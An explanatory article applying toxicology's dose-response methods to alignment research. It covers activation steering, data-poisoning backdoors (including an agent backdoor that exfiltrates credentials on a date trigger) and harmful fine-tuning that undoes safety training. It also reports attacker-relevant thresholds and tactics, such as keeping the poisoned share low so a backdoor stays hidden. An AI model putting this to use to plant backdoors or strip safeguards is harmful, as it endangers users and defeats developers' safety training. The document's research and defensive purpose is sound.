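# Dose-response curves in alignment robustness research: how much intervention it takes to shift a model's behavior

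## What is a dose-response curve, and what is the dose for a language model?

A dose-response curve is a graph that relates the size of an effect to the amount of whatever causes it. Toxicologists and pharmacologists developed the method to compare poisons and drugs, and most of its vocabulary comes from them. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers train them to behave in certain ways, for example to refuse requests for help with serious crimes, and research on alignment robustness examines how well that training holds up under pressure. Much of this research is about how much someone has to do to a model before its behavior changes, just as toxicologists study how much of a poison it takes to cause harm.

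Researchers have measured such amounts for four interventions in particular. In data poisoning, someone slips altered documents into a model's training text, often to plant a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The dose is either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. In one much-cited result, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

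Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In harmful fine-tuning, those examples show the model complying with harmful requests, and it may then refuse such requests less often. The dose is the number of examples, although the number of passes over them also matters.

In many-shot prompting, the dose is the number of worked examples, called shots, that the experimenter puts in the prompt. Each shot shows an assistant answering a request it should refuse, and the experimenter adds one more request after the last shot. The trained model stays the same.

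Activation steering also leaves the trained model unchanged, but it changes the computation while the model writes. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter compares the model's internal activations on text that shows a trait with those on text that suppresses it, extracts a direction from the comparison, and adds a multiple of that direction during generation. The multiplier, or steering strength, is the dose. Its unit differs between models, and the highest strength Pinto applied was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another.

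Documents, training examples, shots and steering strength can't be measured in a common unit, but the experiments that vary them have the same form. The researcher applies several amounts, observes the model's behavior at each, and looks for the amount at which the behavior changes. Toxicologists spent decades working out how to interpret results of this kind.

### From the minimal lethal dose to the median

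In the early twentieth century, toxicologists usually expressed a poison's strength as its "minimal lethal dose". Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, objected that the term made sense only if some dose killed all or most animals of a species while slightly smaller doses killed none. In his own data, deaths rose gradually with dose. When he injected mice with cocaine, 0.3 mg per 20 g of body weight killed none of 20, 0.6 mg killed 61 of 78, and 0.8 mg killed all 20. The dose that killed every mouse was nearly four times the dose that killed an occasional one, and for a dysentery toxin the factor was about 20. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different "minimal" doses for the same poison without either having made a mistake. Trevan proposed replacing the term with the median lethal dose, or LD50, which kills half of a large group. For cocaine in mice, it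 was 0.49 mg.

The reason for the gradual rise is that animals differ. Each mouse has some dose that is just enough to kill it, which Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, calls its tolerance. (Psychologists, he notes, call the same quantity a threshold. In that sense a threshold belongs to one subject, and a population has as many thresholds as it has members.) If all mice had the same tolerance, the curve would jump from 0 to 100 percent at a single dose. With unequal tolerances, any given dose kills every animal whose tolerance is at or below it, so the percentage killed is a running total. If f(λ) is the distribution of tolerances λ over the population, the share that responds to a dose λ₀ is

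P = ∫₀^λ₀ f(λ) dλ

Trevan's smoothed figures for cocaine show how this produces an S-shaped curve. About 1 percent of the mice had a tolerance between 0.2 and 0.3 mg, 15 percent between 0.3 and 0.4, 38 percent between 0.4 and 0.5, and 25 percent between 0.5 and 0.6. The remaining 21 percent were spread thinly up to 1.0 mg. Cumulative mortality therefore goes from 1 to 16 to 54 to 79 percent and then rises slowly toward 100, with the steepest increase where tolerances are most common.

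These tolerances have a long tail on the high side, so the S is lopsided. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, plotted the logarithm of the dose instead, reasoning that biological variation is often proportional, with individuals differing by a percentage rather than a fixed number of milligrams. On that scale, the tolerances usually followed the symmetrical bell curve of a normal distribution. Bliss then converted each percentage killed into the matching number of standard deviations from the center of a normal distribution, added 5 to avoid negative numbers, and called the result a probit. For example, if a fumigant kills 38 of 40 beetles, the 95 percent mortality corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations above the center, which gives a probit of 6.645. Probits usually fall on a straight line when plotted against log dose, and straight lines are much easier to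 fit and compare than S-shaped curves.

Finney's book became a manual for this technique. He traced the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 was studying how often people could correctly judge which of two weights was heavier. In the preface to the second edition, Finney regretted that his examples made the method look like something for insecticide tests. The method needs a stimulus that comes in measurable amounts and a set of subjects that can respond to it, and neither has to be biological.

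### Graded responses, all-or-nothing responses, and the "subject"

Finney calls a response such as death, which either occurs or does not, quantal, or all-or-nothing. He contrasts it with quantitative responses, such as a fall in blood sugar, which vary in size. Both kinds can give an S-shaped curve, so they are easy to confuse. In a curve for a single muscle, the height is how strongly that muscle contracts, whereas in an all-or-nothing curve it is the proportion of subjects that responded. The steepness of an all-or-nothing curve depends largely on how alike the subjects are. Trevan cited measurements in which hearts varied as much as 200-fold in their sensitivity to a drug, and argued that variation on this scale would completely hide the relation between dose and effect within any one heart.

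Studies of language models use both graded and all-or-nothing responses. A judge (a person, a classifier or another model) may score how harmful an answer is from 1 to 10, or may only decide whether the model complied. The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behavior, is an all-or-nothing measure. Finney preferred a graded measurement whenever one was available because it keeps more information, but averaging can lose that information. A mean harm score of 5 could come from answers that are all moderately harmful, or from a mixture of harmless and very harmful ones.

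In many experiments, the prompt takes the place of the mouse. Pinto put about 200 prompts to each model at a range of steering strengths, scored each answer yes or no, and fitted a curve to the results. On this reading, each prompt has its own tolerance, so slight steering changes the answers to some prompts while others need much stronger steering. Tolerance is easier to measure in a prompt than in a mouse, because a steered model carries nothing over from one run to the next and a researcher can try the same prompt at every strength. Toxicologists could rarely measure an individual animal's tolerance with repeated doses, because earlier doses accumulate and death is irreversible.

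The subject may also be a single sampled answer. Language models commonly choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on the first attempt and compliance on the second. (Pinto avoided this by having the models always take the most probable next word.) A success rate of 50 percent might then mean that half of the prompts always succeed or that every prompt succeeds half of the time. Both cases give the same point on the curve, but a model in the second case is much less safe against someone who can try again.

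In poisoning and fine-tuning experiments, the model receives the dose during training, so the natural subject is the training run. Every prompt put to the finished model tests the same dose from the same run. Finney described a corresponding problem with insects. If each batch comes from a single brood, its members resemble one another, and in the extreme case the whole batch responds or none of it does. Experimenters can measure one poisoned model closely with a thousand prompts, but they need a second run to learn how another run at the same dose would turn out. Because training runs are expensive, they may have very few at each dose.

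Trevan calculated how much chance affects results from small groups. If 30 mice receive exactly the median lethal dose, anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent may die by chance (he chose limits that about one group in 370 would fall outside). If five mice receive a dose that kills a quarter of the population and five others receive a dose that kills three quarters, the experiment will rank the two doses correctly about 92 percent of the time and reverse them about 2 percent of the time.

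He also showed that a population of two varieties, one sensitive and one hardy, gives a curve with a kink in the middle, and that if few animals are tested at each dose, the kink will be hidden and the results will appear to follow one smooth, shallow curve. A set of prompts that mixes mild and extreme requests could plausibly have the same effect.

### The four-parameter logistic

Modern work mostly replaces the probit with a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and a simpler formula:

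R(d) = b + (t − b) / (1 + (EC50/d)^h)

R(d) is the response at dose d. The baseline b is the response at zero dose, and the ceiling t is the level the curve approaches at very high doses. The EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between b and t. The exponent h sets the steepness of the curve. Pharmacologists call it the Hill coefficient after the physiologist Archibald Vivian Hill, who in 1910 presented an equation for how oxygen binds to haemoglobin (Aronson, 2019, *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*).

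In an invented case, the dose is the number of fine-tuning examples and the response is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with b = 0.02, t = 0.92, EC50 = 100 and h = 2. At 50 examples, (100/50)² is 4, so the response is 0.02 + 0.90/5 = 0.20. At 100 examples it is 0.02 + 0.90/2 = 0.47, and at 200 it is 0.02 + 0.90/1.25 = 0.74. At 10 examples the response is 0.03, barely above the floor of 0.02, and at 1,000 it is 0.91, close to the ceiling of 0.92.

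This curve describes a hundred requests. Two succeed without any fine-tuning, eight fail at every dose, and the other ninety have tolerances scattered around a median of 100 examples. The first two correspond to insects that would have died without the poison, which Finney also allowed for. A larger exponent h means less scatter. With h = 2, half of the ninety requests have tolerances between about 58 and 173 examples. With h = 8, the same half would lie between 87 and 115, and someone who tested only 50 and 200 examples would see what looked like a sudden jump.

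When the ceiling is below 1, the EC50 differs from the dose at which half of the requests succeed. The EC50 here is 100, the dose halfway up the curve, where the response is 0.47. Half of the requests succeed at a dose of about 107. A lower ceiling widens the gap. If the ceiling were 0.62 and the other values stayed the same, the EC50 would still be 100, but half of the requests would succeed only at 200. With a ceiling of 0.45, no dose would make half of them succeed. A published "50 percent dose" could be either the EC50 or the dose at which half of the requests succeed. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, which describes a widely used software package, calls these the relative and absolute effective doses and considers the absolute kind usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses.

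The logistic curve has a straight-line form too, based on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behavior divided by the probability of its absence. When the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the formula rearranges to

log(R / (1 − R)) = h × (log d − log EC50)

so that log-odds rise in a straight line with log dose, with slope h. Other baselines and ceilings bend the line. In the invented case above, doubling the dose from 50 to 100 raises the log-odds (in natural logarithms) by 1.27, doubling it again raises them by 1.17, and the next two doublings add 0.83 and 0.39. Nothing about the model has changed along the way, and the flattening comes entirely from the ceiling of 0.92. Replacing the left-hand side with log((R − b)/(t − R)) restores the straight line, with 1.39 for every doubling, but for this the researcher has to know the ceiling, and that means testing doses high enough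 to reach it.

Finney thought the choice between normal, logistic and similar curves seldom mattered, because they differ visibly only at the extremes and only a very large body of data could tell them apart. In Pinto's comparison of the same model in two settings, however, the estimated difference between the two EC50s varied by up to a factor of three depending on the family of curve, and the four-parameter logistic fitted best in only one case of five. The direction of the difference was the same under every family. It seems safer to trust such fits for which of two EC50s is larger than for exactly how far apart they are.

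A more basic assumption is that the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose increases. A mouse killed by one dose would also have died from a larger one, but a strongly steered model may stop producing sensible text. In one of Pinto's cases, with the model OLMo-2-7B, the response rose almost to its maximum at a steering strength of 30, then fell back to about zero by 43, where the output was incoherent. The fitting procedure still returned an EC50 of 37, where the response was already falling. Pinto excluded the case, although it would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

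### Potency, efficacy and relative potency

The parameters of the curve describe separate properties of an intervention. Potency is how little of it is needed for a given effect, and a lower EC50 means higher potency. Efficacy is the largest effect it can reach at any dose. Aronson illustrates the difference with a series of related salts that make tissue contract. The ethyl and hexyl salts can both produce the full contraction, but the hexyl salt does so at lower concentrations and is therefore more potent. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts also differ in potency, but none produces the full contraction at any concentration, so their efficacy is lower. An attack on a language model could likewise take effect after a handful of examples but never exceed a success rate of 30 percent. It would have higher potency but lower efficacy than an attack that needs a thousand examples and reaches 95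 percent, so which one is "stronger" depends on the property meant.

Toxicologists compare two interventions by their relative potency, the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. Finney compares two plant-derived insecticides. Rotenone killed half of the insects at 4.84 mg per liter, and a concentrate of a related substance, deguelin, did so at 13.04 mg per liter, so rotenone was 2.70 times as potent. The ratio is useful because it also applies at other levels of kill, provided the two straightened lines are parallel. Finney checked that they were, after setting aside three readings at low concentrations that did not fit.

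If the lines are not parallel, the ratio depends on the response level. The table gives the doses needed to reach three levels of response on four curves, all with a baseline of 0.02. Curve A is the one worked out above.

| Response | A: ceiling 0.92, EC50 100, h = 2 | B: ceiling 0.92, EC50 300, h = 2 | C: ceiling 0.92, EC50 300, h = 1 | D: ceiling 0.62, EC50 100, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 150 | 75 | 65 |
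| 0.47 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 173 |
| 0.74 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | never reached |

B needs three times the dose of A at every level, so "A is three times as potent as B" fully describes how they differ. C has the same EC50 as B but rises more gradually, so it needs 1.5, 3 or 6 times the dose of A, depending on the level. D needs a higher dose than A at each level it can reach, and it cannot reach the last one. Comparing only EC50s would make D and A look equally potent, because their EC50s are the same.

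The formula shows why. Solved for the dose, it reads

d = EC50 × ((R − b) / (t − R))^(1/h)

When one divides the dose on one curve by the dose on another at the same response, the bracketed terms cancel only if both curves have the same baseline, ceiling and exponent. The ratio of doses then equals the ratio of the two EC50s at every response level. A fixed ratio is a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis, so the two curves have the same shape and one is shifted sideways. In *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019) state the condition for two drugs as equal maximal effects and equal Hill coefficients, and describe it as central but rare. They can assume equal baselines because untreated cells are the same whichever drug is added. Two language models may well differ in how often they comply before any intervention, so their baselines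 have to be checked as well.

Drug regulation builds this check into the procedure. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, statisticians tested whether each sample's curve was equivalent to the standard's in ceiling, range and slope, and estimated relative potency only for samples that passed. Elsewhere, researchers often skip the check. *Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) warns that toxicologists typically report relative potency as a constant even where the shapes of the curves rule that out, which can mislead investigators and policymakers. It proposes reporting relative potency as a function of dose or response instead. Finney doubted that "relative potency" would keep much useful meaning for substances that act in entirely different ways.

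Pinto applied these distinctions to steering, comparing each model in ordinary chat with the same model working as an agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Gemma-3-12B reached half of its maximal response at a strength of 2,320 in chat and 1,434 as an agent. Qwen2.5-7B, when steered to induce a trait, did so at 33.0 and 20.6. As agents, both models needed about 62 percent of the chat dose, although the raw differences were 886 and 12.4. The 62 percent figure applies only at half-maximal response. Pinto tested for a pure sideways shift of the curve in five cases and ruled it out in three.

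Earlier work compared steering in agents and in chat at a single strength, dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. Pinto recalculated this ratio along the whole curve for Llama-3.1-8B and found that it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Researchers testing only one strength could therefore have concluded that agent use nearly eliminates the effect of steering in this model or slightly increases it, depending on the strength they chose.

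## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a behavior?

An attacker who covertly plants a backdoor controls only a small part of a model's training text. That part can be measured as a number of documents or as a share of the text. The two measures are interchangeable for a single model, but developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more documents as models grow. Earlier work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected largely from the web, usually assumed that the attacker controls a share such as 0.1 percent. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could hope to place. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the size of a large model's training set does not protect it.

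### Separating the count from the share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out which unit predicts success. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and training length, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

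The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer or refuse requests. They measured it by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

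The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens on which the 600-million-parameter model normally trained. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was only 0.00016 percent, about 22 times smaller, and the attack worked equally well. A hundred documents contain 168,000 tokens, or 0.0028 percent of the 6 billion tokens in the smallest training set. The attack failed there even though the poisoned share was 17 times the share at which it succeeded in the largest model, so no single threshold defined as a share of the training data can explain both results.

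In most of these runs, model size and the amount of text rose together, so two opposite effects could have canceled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The largest model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens, and the smallest model's contained one per 48 million. The runs with half and double the usual text address this because they vary the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the result held there too. Souly and colleagues also continued training a half-trained Pythia-6.9B on data with between 0.1 and 5 percent poison, this time to make it switch from English to German after the trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples in training, and the percentage made little difference.

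The experiment tested only three doses, so it places the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The threshold could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing which runs passed. For example, if the number of documents needed grew with the fifth root of the amount of training text, it would only have doubled between the smallest training set and the largest. Measurements taken during training narrow down the possible difference. With 500 documents, perplexity rose after the model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents in every combination, and the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout. With 250, the agreement was looser. Three doses are too few to show whether the rise is a true discontinuity or only a steep curve.

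### What "near-constant" means in numbers

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they could test many more doses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples into sets of 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. Varying the amount of clean data a hundredfold made little difference to the attack success rate. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. At all three training set sizes, success passed 80 percent between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

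An automated search for formulas gave the following fit for the Llama runs, where S is the attack success rate, p the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole training set:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Without poison, S is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. As p grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and S approaches a ceiling of 0.86. The EC50 is about 15 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 19 for n = 100,000, so a hundred times more data raises the requirement by roughly a fifth. In the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80 percent success rises by about 17 percent over the same range. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is why the paper's title uses "near-constant". The formula for the Pythia runs does not depend on n. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the finding that growth is small is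 more reliable than the exact form of that growth.

The amount of clean data hardly matters in these experiments, but the learning rate and the placement of the poisoned examples do. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. At the highest rate tested, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80 percent success, and at a rate 16 times lower it needed 90 examples. This 4.5-fold difference is much larger than the effect of a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. When the learning rate fell during training, as it commonly does, poisoned examples placed at the end were much less effective than those spread throughout.

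The way poisoned examples are distributed across training batches also matters. A model updates its parameters once per batch. In the Pythia experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of each poisoned batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and that putting many poisoned examples into one update makes some of them redundant. In another test, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough for a high success rate, but at 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples. The result was the same whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

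If this explanation is right, the number of training updates that contain poison is a better measure of the dose than the number of poisoned documents. The difference is small in a realistic attack on pretraining, because poisoned documents are so sparse that almost every one falls in a separate update. The difference matters more in fine-tuning, where a few hundred poisoned examples may share a few dozen updates.

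### A behavior that needed at least 750 examples

The number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data had separate effects in a later experiment on an agent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who trains and publishes the model. Once the system date reaches a certain year, the backdoor makes the agent add a hidden command that sends out the user's credentials. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 percent of triggered requests.

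No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, whatever the amount of benign data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the training set didn't decide the outcome, even at 750 examples, where it was as high as 49 percent. When the researchers grouped the runs by share, they found no steady trend.

Near the boundary, the results depended heavily on chance. In one combination, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent, although their training losses (a measure of how well a model fits its training data) were almost identical. With several seeds per dose, it makes sense to plot the share of runs in which the model learns the backdoor.

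Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents determines whether the backdoor installs but not how strong it is afterwards. The second conclusion follows partly from the definition of an installed backdoor, since every installed run has a success rate between 90 and 100 percent, which leaves little room for differences in strength.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how often the model ran the hidden command without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned than benign examples, 31 ran it on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than benign examples had a rate that low. An attacker who wants the backdoor to remain hidden therefore has to use a minimum number of poisoned examples and keep their share at or below one half. Souly and colleagues had not tested mixtures with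 more poisoned than clean examples.

### One dose, two thresholds

A simpler behavior required far fewer poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples taught the models only to reply "Sure" when the trigger was present and contained no harmful answers. The share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100 percent between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, regardless of training-set or model size.

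Once the count passed 50, the 1-billion-parameter model followed "Sure" with harmful text for about 80 percent of triggered requests, compared with less than 15 percent of requests without the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, "Sure" also became almost universal past about 50 examples, but the model then stopped, and harmful answers stayed near zero at every dose up to 400. In pharmacological terms, the poison had about the same potency in both models for producing "Sure", with a threshold of about 50 examples, but its efficacy for producing harmful text was high in the first model and almost zero in the second.

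The result also depended on the clean data. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training set, "Sure" became universal only beyond about 150 poisoned examples, and harmful answers from the small Llama model reached about 20 percent. In GPT-3.5-turbo, enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 2,500 examples without adding poisoned ones reduced harmful answers to prompts without the trigger from about 15 percent to almost none. Like the runs in *SilentCall*, these results suggest that clean data does more to confine a backdoor to its trigger than to prevent it.

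### A large dose and a delayed effect

Both of those attacks take place during fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning only the pretraining text could later make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents through three further stages of training on clean data. Their main dose was 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

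At this dose, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of characters. For single attempts, the rates were 50.9 and 1.8 percent. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the trigger. With documents written in another style at the same dose, the file path triggered the command for only 3.2 percent of prompts.

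The researchers then lowered the dose for the rare string, with one run at each level. Success at the end of training was 20.0 percent at a share of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. The last two figures represent 8 and 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to show the shape of a curve. Hu and colleagues attribute the apparent rise at the lowest dose to noise. The fall from 20.0 percent may also be exaggerated, because the run they used for the highest dose was the best of three, whose success rates ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

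The lowest dose, 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens, had almost no effect on the target behavior, even though it was slightly larger than the 420,000-token dose that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The poison's effect was mostly not visible right after pretraining. With the rare-string trigger, success averaged 0.4 percent at that point and 13.1 percent after the first round of fine-tuning, which contained no poison. The researchers attribute this to the model not having learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests, so it can't yet act on what it learned in pretraining. With the file-path trigger, however, the 4-billion-parameter models already averaged 30.2 percent after pretraining, although the three runs ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent.

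This experiment shows that susceptibility can depend on model size even when the count and share of poisoned documents are both fixed. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1 percent in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Because every model read the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether count or share is the better unit.

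### How backdoors fade

Training on clean data after the poison can also weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia model, the rate of German replies fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further clean pretraining. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with different mixtures of poison and clean text. All of them worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds, and one that started to drop sooner than another was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. The response right after poisoning therefore doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced success to nearly zero, regardless of how much poison the model had seen.

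Clean examples remove a planted behavior much faster when they contradict it. The researchers took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned to switch to German from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these clean examples brought the attack's success rate below 30 percent. Hu and colleagues continued training on clean data for much longer, with well over 100,000 examples in the first stage alone, yet the success rate with the file-path trigger stayed above 90 percent in their largest model. This may be because none of that clean data dealt with the trigger, or because the initial dose of poisoned data was enormous.

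Clean text has little effect on a planted behavior when it is mixed with the poisoned documents, but a large effect when it comes after them. In a mixture, new poisoned examples keep arriving and can make up for what the model forgets in between. Once they stop, the model keeps forgetting and nothing offsets the loss. A complete report of a poisoning dose would therefore include how much clean training followed it.

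### General damage follows the share

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and for this response researchers have used the share as the unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with various shares ε of poisoned tokens, and measured perplexity on clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

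Δ ≈ C × ε^a

This curve has no threshold, because any amount of poison does some damage. It also has no ceiling, and therefore no EC50. Its exponent, a, describes how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoned share does. If the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the damage falls to a ten-thousandth when a is 2, but only to a tenth when a is 0.5.

There is a simple reason to expect an exponent of 2. Training minimizes a weighted average of the error on clean text, with weight 1 − ε, and the error on poison, with weight ε. A small ε moves the best parameter values by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean error is flat at its minimum, a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, and hence to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent must be a whole number, and normally 2, whenever the errors are smooth functions with a well-defined minimum.

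The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. To explain this, the researchers analyzed a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring these examples limits the poison's influence but loses information, and the best compromise gives a fractional exponent. If q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data are scarce relative to the number of quantities to be learned, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. The results are exact for the simplified model, but applying them to language models requires further assumptions about how those models train.

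The poisoned documents' share of the training data is a natural unit for general damage because adding clean text reduces their weight in the average. A backdoor depends on what follows its trigger, so if the trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text gives the model no evidence against the planted association. This plausibly explains why the number of poisoned documents predicts the backdoor while their share predicts general damage, even when the same documents cause both.

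### Why the counts differ so much

The table lists the amounts next to the behavior, the stage of training and the standard for success. (In the last row the trigger is the rare string and the model has 4 billion parameters.)

| Study | Behavior | Stage of poisoning | Standard for success | Poisoned documents or examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | More than 100, at most 250 |
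| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 80 percent of replies | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Reply begins with "Sure" | Fine-tuning | Nearly all replies | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command by an agent | Fine-tuning | 90 percent of requests | At least 750, commonly 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command by an agent | Pretraining, with clean stages afterwards | One success in 32 attempts | About 500,000, for 10.5 percent of prompts |

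Differences in the standard for success explain some of the spread, but probably not much. In the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the required success rate from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1.9. The learning rate can account for another factor of 4 or 5, and the studies used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. *SilentCall*, for instance, went through its 750 examples twice, for a total of 1,500 exposures.

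Some behaviors also require the model to learn more than others. "Sure" is a single word, and gibberish can be any nonsense. The agent in *SilentCall* has to reproduce an exact command, usually alongside the correct one, and distinguish one year from the years before it. Hu and colleagues' agents had to apply what they had learned in pretraining to a format they had never seen with the trigger. Such behaviors seem likely to need more examples, but none of these experiments varied the complexity of the behavior while keeping the training the same. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of examples needed grows with complexity.

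"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that, for a given behavior and way of training, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes as clean data and model size increase. The pretraining experiments covered models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens. Within that range, a developer can't count on more clean text to dilute the poison. The result doesn't mean that 250 documents can plant any behavior, or that a backdoor will survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

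## How much harmful fine-tuning does it take to undo safety training?

Harmful fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often in general, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. The attacker needs either a copy of the model's parameters or access to a service that fine-tunes a company's model on customers' data. Reports of such attacks usually give the dose as the number of training examples, which is only part of the dose.

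### The parts of a fine-tuning dose

The number of parameter updates, or steps, in a training run depends on three settings:

updates = examples × passes over the examples ÷ batch size

Two fine-tuning runs with the same number of examples can deliver very different doses, partly because they can make different numbers of updates. A run that uses 100 examples once, with a batch size of 20 examples per update, makes 5 updates, while a run that uses the same 100 ten times with a batch size of 4 makes 250. The dose also depends on the learning rate and on the share of harmful examples, which affects how much of each update pushes the model toward harmful behavior.

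The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, list the settings of ten earlier studies that fine-tuned models to bring out biological knowledge with potential for misuse. One study went up to 3,000 updates but used at most 1,000 different examples, in batches of one. Another used up to 54,258 examples, in batches of up to 128, and stopped at 500 updates. Counted in updates, the 3,000-update study gave the larger dose by a factor of six. Counted in examples, it gave the smaller one by a factor of 54. (These are the highest values each study reported, and they may come from separate runs.)

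### From ten examples to a hundred in five thousand

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on up to 100. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Both models had lost most of their safety training and complied with harmful instructions they had never seen. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe.

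Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on widely used, harmless instruction-following datasets weakened the safety of both models, though less than harmful examples did. To isolate the effect of harmful examples, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison model that went through the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the baseline would overstate that effect.

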